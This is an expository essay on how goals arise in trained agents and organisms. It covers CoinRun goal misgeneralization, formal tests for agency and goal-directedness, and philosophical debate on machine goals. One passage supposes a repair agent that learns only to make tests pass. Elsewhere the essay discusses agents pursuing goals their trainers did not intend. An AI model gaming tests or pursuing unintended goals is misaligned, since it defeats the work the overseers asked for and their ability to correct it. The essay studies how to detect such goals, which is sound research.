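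A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let c be 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. Let e be 2, because the end of the level is always to the right and is easier to see than the coin. The agent computes the score ac + be and moves right if it is positive and left if it is negative. Training adjusts a and b until the score is 1 whenever the agent should move right. Both weights start at zero and grow in proportion to their signals, so b is always twice a. They stop at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.

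The agent now gets every training example exactly right, so the objective produces no further change in the weights. If someone moves the coin to the left, the score is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, and the agent goes right. The weights a = 1 and b = 0 would have done equally well in training and would have led the agent to the coin. The starting weights and the strength of the signals, not the objective, determined which solution the agent learned.

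Training on varied examples removes the ambiguity. If some training levels have the coin to the left and require a score of −1 there, the only solution is a = 1 and b = 0. Likewise, in the CoinRun experiments, the more often the coin was in a random place during training, the less often the agent ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that variation over a small range can be enough. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

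Success rates alone can hide an agent's failure to learn the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, which later got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent, so the trained agent's success rate is little evidence that it had even partly learned the intended goal. Its small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava, and when it missed the coin, it kept moving right. A second agent, trained by a different method, continued to learn in the test levels without receiving any reward there, and turned back for coins in places where the standard agent got stuck.

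On the selected-effects view, the standard agent's tendency to move right has the function of getting the coin, because the tendency survived training by leading to the coin. This is odd, because the agent pursues the end of the level. As with the bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical, what training or selection rewarded is a poor guide to behaviour in a new setting.

These were small networks trained on one game, so their failure rates cannot be used to estimate those of current language-model agents, which learn from large amounts of text before any training by reward. But the same ambiguity can arise for these agents. Suppose trainers reward an agent whenever the software it repairs passes a set of tests. If the tests catch every fault and the agent cannot alter them, an agent that learned only to make the tests pass would earn the same reward as one that learned to repair software.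 To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to construct a task in which repairing the fault differs from making the tests pass.

Language-model agents also complicate the question of where goals come from, because a user normally states the task in words. The request sets the agent's goal somewhat as a thermostat's dial sets the target temperature. Training explains why the agent acts on requests, how it interprets them, and what it does when they leave something open, while the request explains why it is repairing a particular program.

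### Who sets the standard

People write the training objective, choose the examples and decide when to stop. Their choices explain much of what a trained agent pursues, including many goals they did not intend, since they also chose the levels in which the coin was always at the end. But this explanation traces the agent's goal to people who already had goals, as Ellis and Drossel's explanation of a sorting program did.

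Bacteria with certain receptors found more sugar and left more descendants, which inherited the receptors. "Fitness" summarises this outcome. Evolution differs from training mainly in that nobody wrote down a standard for the bacterium, and nothing has to measure fitness or aim at it. Explaining the thermostat's set point by the comfort of the heated room's occupant introduced another preference to explain. The reproduction of the bacterium's ancestors explains its preference without adding another, because reproducing more than one's neighbours is not a preference.

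Explaining goals by selection requires things that last long enough to reproduce and that pass on their differences, which is why some theorists hold that selection presupposes self-maintenance. The explanation also depends on the environment. If sugar had been poisonous, selection would have favoured cells that swam away from it. Chemistry and geology can explain these conditions without mentioning goals, at least in principle.

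Explaining an outcome by selection also doesn't show that it is good for anyone. Selection explains why salmon swim upriver to die, but this doesn't imply that they ought to, or that they would be worse off if they stayed at sea. People can recognise that evolution gave them a taste for sugar because that taste led their ancestors to food, and still drink artificially sweetened tea. Trainers who discover that an agent runs past the coin differ from evolution because they had an outcome in mind and can change the levels and retrain the agent.

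## Testing for goals in engineered agents

Trainers can correct an agent that runs past the coin only if they first discover what it is pursuing. Watching it in the training levels won't reveal this, because an agent that pursues the coin and one that heads for the end of the level behave identically there. Researchers have proposed several formal tests for goals in machines. Some change the machine's surroundings, others measure how well a goal predicts its behaviour, and a few examine its internal workings.

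### Whether the controller adapts

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

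The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that tries to go left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse is an agent, it switches to trying to go left. It also switches if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice now makes it slip three times in four.

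The experimenter can then find out whether the mouse seeks the cheese or a particular square by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that seeks only cheese no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, while a mouse that seeks the right-hand square keeps adjusting.

The thermostat that holds a room at 18.5°C when it is 5°C outside fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room by as much as it used to warm it, the thermostat still turns the heater up as the room gets colder, which cools the room further. After an hour the temperature is about 14.4°C and falling ever faster. A controller that occasionally gave the heater a short pulse and checked which way the temperature moved could detect the change, reverse its signal and bring the room back to 18.5°C. That controller would be an agent. Without this check, it would not be an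 agent, although it would control a room with a normally wired heater just as well.

Most agents trained by reinforcement learning resemble the controller with its checking disabled. Their weights are fixed after training, so they follow the same policy even if their actions have new effects. Kenton and colleagues say that the training process is an agent, because training in the changed environment would produce a different policy. Similarly, a thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater had cooled the room. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

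Language-model agents are harder to classify. Their weights are usually fixed during use, but if an agent reads that two commands have swapped meanings, it can swap the commands it gives. It can therefore adapt to changes it is told about or discovers during a task.

Including the creation process in the test can also give the wrong answer about what an agent pursues. If the trainers in CoinRun had put the coin on the left, training would have produced an agent that went left. The training process adapts to the position of the coin, so the test identifies the coin as the goal, but the finished agent pursues the end of the level. The test identifies the outcome that the trainers rewarded, which helps to explain the agent's goal but differs from it.

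The method is guaranteed to work only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose the best policy after every change, and investigators must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like. The method fails when a person and a robot share a goal, because it assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

How an agent adapts can also reveal what it has learned about its surroundings. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a doctor who treats patients with diseases that an investigator cannot observe directly. By changing which diseases the patients have and watching how the doctor's treatments change, the investigator can work out how often the diseases occur together and whether one causes the other. In simulations, the method remained accurate even when the agent's decisions were often somewhat worse than optimal.

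### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. An investigator chooses a decision to study and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of success an agent could achieve, the investigator finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents that pursue the goal with different degrees of skill and have no other habits. The score is how much better the best of them predicts the actual decisions than random guessing does:

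MEG = max E[log π(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. D is the decision, n is the number of options, π is one of the policies, and E is the average over what the agent actually does.

Suppose cheese is on the left or the right equally often, and a mouse goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.9. The average base-2 logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = −0.47. The average for random guessing is log₂ ½ = −1, so the mouse scores −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

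Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, and no agent can score above zero for an outcome it cannot affect. A mouse that avoids the cheese nine times in ten also scores 0.53 bits, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

One test of the measure used a simulated agent that has to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares without falling off a cliff, while gusts of wind push it towards the edge. The agent's score fell as more of its moves were made at random. It also fell when the goal area was enlarged, even though the agent still followed the best policy, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when it was instead based on the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. The agent always headed for the nearest squares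 in the goal area, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its path better than the real goal did.

A system can do well on this test without what most people would call a goal. A marble released on either side of a bowl always rolls towards the bottom. If an investigator treats its direction as a decision, the hypothesis that it seeks the bottom predicts every roll, and the marble scores a full bit. The adaptation test excludes the marble because it would roll down whatever the consequences.

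The score also depends on the situations in which the investigator observes the agent. In training levels where the coin and the end of the level are both on the right, an agent that always goes right scores 1 bit for either goal. If the coin is on the left half the time, the agent's score for the coin drops to zero, but its score for the end stays at 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish real goals from spurious ones.

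The measure also cannot separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent affects an outcome only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as highly for that variable as for the outcome. An investigator can therefore detect an agent's goal for next week from how it influences tomorrow's events, but cannot tell from the scores which of the two it ultimately pursues.

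For language models, the choice of outcome matters even more. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same input can get the maximum score for its own output, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. A better outcome might be whether a program the model was asked to repair now works. The investigator must also include the user's instruction in the definition of the goal, since an agent that follows requests pursues different outcomes for different users.

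In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from small tasks, then checked how fully it used those abilities in a larger task that required them. Most models fell short of what they could have done, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. This method measures how fully a model pursues a goal that someone has given it. It does not test whether the model has other goals, and the results may not apply to later models.

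### Reading beliefs into a machine

Biehl and Virgo (*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, 2022) ask whether a machine's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world. An interpretation assigns each internal state a set of probabilities about the world. It is consistent if these probabilities change with each new input as probability theory requires. The machine counts as solving the POMDP if its actions are also the best ones given those beliefs and some goal.

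For example, suppose that a coin lies to the left or right of a machine whose sensor reports the correct side three times in four. A counter inside the machine goes up by one at each report of "right" and down by one at each report of "left". The machine turns right when the count is positive and left when it is negative. Each report of "right" triples the odds that the coin is on the right, so a count of 2 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The counter tracks the odds exactly, and turning towards the more likely side is the best way to get the coin.

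The same machine has an equally consistent interpretation with the opposite goal. If the sensor is wrong three times in four, a count of 2 means odds of 9 to 1 that the coin is on the left, so the machine avoids it by turning right. Biehl and Virgo do not require an interpretation to match the machine's real environment, and they leave out how the machine was made. Information about its environment or its origin could help an investigator choose between the two goals.

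Interpretations of this kind are not completely arbitrary. The John Templeton Foundation's project description *Bayesian agents in a physical world* points out that some systems can be interpreted as agents in several ways, and others not at all. If the counter ignored its sensor, for instance, we could not interpret it as learning from it.

In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) describe how Virgo, Baltieri and their colleagues developed the approach in papers published in 2025. In those papers, they argue that any successful regulator can be interpreted as having a model of what it regulates. This includes Braitenberg vehicles, simple carts whose sensors connect directly to their motors. Horibe and Suzuki point out that this work starts from a successful regulator and does not explain how it came to exist. Ohmura and colleagues make a related objection to all approaches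 that treat a system as if it had goals. They argue that predicting behaviour this way does not reveal the mechanism that produces it.

### The same behaviour with different wiring

Two machines can behave identically and still have different internal causes. In a 2018 essay, *A Tale of Two Animats*, the neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis compared two kinds of small simulated brain that had evolved in the same environment and were equally fit. In one, signals ran only forwards, from the sensors to the motors, while the other had elements that influenced one another in both directions. She argued that only the second formed an independent entity, and that whether goals mean anything to a system depends on what the system is as well as what it does.

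Her argument relies on integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. Its main quantity, Φ, measures how much a system's effects on itself would change if someone cut it at its weakest point. Φ is zero if influence runs only one way between two parts, as in a brain with only forward connections.

In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) used this theory to compare two descriptions of one simulated agent. The agent moves left or right beneath falling blocks to catch those 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those 4 or 5 units wide, and it succeeds 97.7 per cent of the time. In its simple form, it has two sensors, three internal elements and two motors. The researchers replaced each internal element and motor with a box of 10 to 17 logic gates, which takes four small steps to do what the original did in one. The new agent has 72 elements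 and behaves exactly like the simple one.

For the 43 gates that make up the three internal elements, Φ was only 0.032 because the weakest connection directly affected just two gates. When the researchers treated each box as a single element, cutting the same connection had wider effects and Φ was higher.

Albantakis and colleagues also looked for the cause of a move to the left, which happens when the first motor is on and the second is off. In the description with individual gates, each motor's output gate had its own cause one small time step earlier, but the two gates' combined state had no joint cause. In the macro description, which uses whole boxes, the combined state of one sensor and two internal elements caused the motors' combined state, with a strength of 0.35 bits. They conclude that the gates are enough to predict the move, but that only the macro description explains why the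 agent made it.

Much of this contrast arises because the two descriptions cover different lengths of time. One step in the macro description covers four small steps, and both motors depend on the output of a shared internal element four small steps earlier. The researchers traced the causes back through the gates and found that the outputs of the internal boxes were especially important. A gate-level explanation can therefore include the common cause if it goes back far enough. Kim could add that the complete state of the gates and sensors determines the move in either description.

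A high Φ also indicates little about what an agent pursues. The motors send no signals back to the internal elements, so swapping the connections that move the agent left and right would send it the wrong way without changing Φ for any given internal state.

Measures of downward causation based on synergy have the same weakness. Suppose two lamps are each on or off at random, and the cheese is on the right if they match and on the left if they differ. A mouse that finds it nine times in ten must be using both lamps, because neither alone shows where the cheese is. The lamps together carry 0.53 bits of information about its move, all of it synergistic. If a single lamp marked the side with the cheese, the same success rate would involve no synergy. A mouse that avoided the cheese nine times in ten would have the same synergy as one that found it. The measure therefore shows that the mouse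 combines two cues, but it does not help identify its goal.

Horibe and Suzuki describe agency as involving a loop in which a system summarises the state of its own parts and the summary then constrains what the parts do. They propose that measures of effective information, downward causation and closure can help an observer detect this loop. They also find the first half of the loop in artificial networks that learn to compress their inputs, but they do not count those networks as having goals of their own, because people assigned their objectives. In their theory, whether a system has its own goals depends on the history of its objective, which none of the measures includes.

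### Looking for a target inside a network

Causal abstraction can show more directly what a network pursues. It requires a simple model and a detailed one to give matching results under corresponding interventions. An investigator proposes a simple model, such as "the agent represents a target and moves towards it", and guesses which internal signal represents the target. The investigator then performs an interchange intervention, running the network with the target in two different places and copying the signal from one run into the other. If the guess is right, the network should act as if the target had moved, although the scene has not changed.

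The earlier model of a coin-seeking agent with two weights shows how the test works. In a training level, the agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 adds a coin signal of 0.2 to an end-of-level signal of 0.8, and moves right because the total is positive. If we copy in the coin signal from a level with the coin on the left, the total stays positive and the agent still moves right. If we instead copy in the end-of-level signal from a specially made level with its end on the left, the total becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the agent moves left. For the agent with weights of 1 and 0, only the coin signal affects which way it moves, so the experiment distinguishes the two agents.

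In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues ran similar experiments on a larger network, which steers a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They found 11 internal channels that tracked the position of the cheese, and they could partly control where the mouse went by altering the activity in those channels.

A signal can pass an interchange test without representing a target. In an open level, a signal that means "the coin is on the left" has the same effect as one that means "go left next". An investigator can tell them apart by adding a wall, so that the agent must first step right to reach a coin on the left. Copying in a target signal should then produce the whole detour, while copying in a movement signal should send the agent into the wall.

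The rule that translates between the network and the simple model is a more serious source of error. Suppose the first layer of a network only copies three switches, and later layers compute their parity. If the translation rule can itself compute parity, an investigator can find a "parity variable" in the first layer even though the rule, not the layer, computes it. Changing that variable will still have the expected effect on the output. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match almost any network to any algorithm. Researchers often allow only simple translations for this reason, but then they may miss a target that the network represents in a complicated way.

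Interchange interventions can also put a network into states that it never reaches on its own, where its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works. A match in the situations tested may not hold elsewhere, and a partial match is hard to interpret. If copying a signal redirects an agent 80 per cent of the time, the remaining cases could be noise or evidence of a second goal.

MacDermott and colleagues think that understanding a network's internal algorithm could have two advantages over measuring its behaviour: the investigator might not have to guess which outcomes matter to the agent, and the answer might still hold in new surroundings. In 2024 they considered this research to be at an early stage. They hope to combine the two approaches by using a network's internal states to define the candidate goals.

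### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three requirements for an agent. The first, individuality, is that it must distinguish itself from its surroundings. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) summarises the second, interactional asymmetry, as the ability to initiate actions, and the third, normativity, as acting according to one's own goals and norms.

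Individuality has to come from the system itself. If an outside agent draws the boundary, one can ask what draws the boundary around that agent, and so on without end. Simon McGregor objected in 2016 that the three requirements are hard to express mathematically, and proposed describing systems from an observer's point of view instead.

In *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents*, Baltieri and Suzuki (2025) use a single notation to compare several theories, including the free energy principle, integrated information theory and dynamical systems, against these requirements. They prefer to ask when a system behaves as if it were an agent, which commits them to less than claiming that it is one. Similarly, they define an action as something that can be treated as if the system had intervened on its environment. They argue that existing theories are each limited but can work together.

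The tests for machines also differ in how they treat the three requirements:

| Test | Boundary of the system | Actions | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | the investigator chooses the variables | experiments identify the decisions | experiments identify the outcomes that matter |
| MacDermott and colleagues | the investigator chooses the variables | the investigator chooses the decisions | the investigator supplies candidates to compare |
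| Biehl and Virgo | the description of the machine fixes it | the machine's outputs | part of the interpretation |
| Albantakis and colleagues | the elements with the highest Φ | the states of the motors | Φ does not identify them |

Of these approaches, only integrated information theory derives the boundary from the system. The result can be surprising, as when it excludes the simulated agent's sensors and motors because they are connected to the internal elements in only one direction. Kenton and colleagues' experiments can identify a goal the investigator had not thought of, if the relevant outcome is among the variables. None of the four approaches requires a goal to be the system's own in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense.

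*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) considers a software agent that operates on a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. A cryptographic key gives the agent an identity, and it acts on its surroundings by sending transactions. It must pay fees to keep operating. Finding food is a norm of an animal's own, but the paper argues that earning money is not a norm of the agent's own if the agent stops only because someone wired in a rule to halt it. To have a norm of its own, the agent would have to produce the organisation whose survival sets the norm.

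### Whether machines can have goals of their own

Johannes Jaeger, Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman use the same requirement to argue that the goals of today's machines all come from outside the machines. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself, so food and danger affect whether it continues to exist. A program can do its task well or badly, but on their view the task matters only to the people who use the program, because a computer does not have to rebuild itself.

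Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) conclude in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that any agency machines appear to have reflects the agency of the people who made them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives.

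The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is a counterexample to the claim that machines pursue only the objectives people programmed. Jaeger and his colleagues can reply that the agent's goal still came from outside, because people chose the reward and the training levels.

A second reply is that organisms do not choose their basic goals either, since natural selection gave the bacterium its attraction to sugar. Horibe and Suzuki mention that *E. coli* responds to rising temperature by suppressing genes for respiration, since warmth tends to precede a shortage of oxygen. If this relationship reverses, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki regard this as evidence that the response belongs to the bacterium's own organisation. But weakening the response takes generations of evolution, much as changing an agent with fixed weights takes retraining.

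Self-production still distinguishes the bacterium from the computer, because sugar helps the bacterium replace its proteins, whereas the coin does nothing to maintain the computer. A defender of the organisational account can therefore say that the bacterium's goal serves the bacterium, whatever its history. In this sense, current machines lack goals of their own. They may still pursue their goals just as persistently, and that persistence is what matters to someone who has to predict or control them. The organisational account is also controversial when applied to organisms, and Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) asks whether the claim that life devises its own goals serves a scientific purpose.

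The argument also leaves open whether engineers could build a machine that produces itself. A robot that made its own replacement parts and gathered its own energy would meet much of the requirement, especially if the parts that made repairs also needed repair. Jaeger and his colleagues could accept this and say that such a robot would no longer be a machine in their sense. Their claim would then be about a type of organisation, and would apply to anything organised that way, whether grown or manufactured.

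In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman make a separate argument about new possibilities. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody could list all its uses in advance. They argue that organisms can notice such opportunities and form new goals around them, while an algorithm can only search a space of possibilities that its design already defines.

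One reply is that a fixed set of symbols does not limit a program to a fixed list of ideas. People can use the fixed set of letters on a keyboard to describe a use for a screwdriver that nobody has thought of before. Language models can also suggest unusual uses for objects, although defenders of the argument can attribute these to the human writing the models were trained on. An experimenter could test this by giving an agent a newly invented tool and a task that requires using it in a way its inventor had not considered. Success would count against a strict limit on finding new uses, even if a person had set the task.
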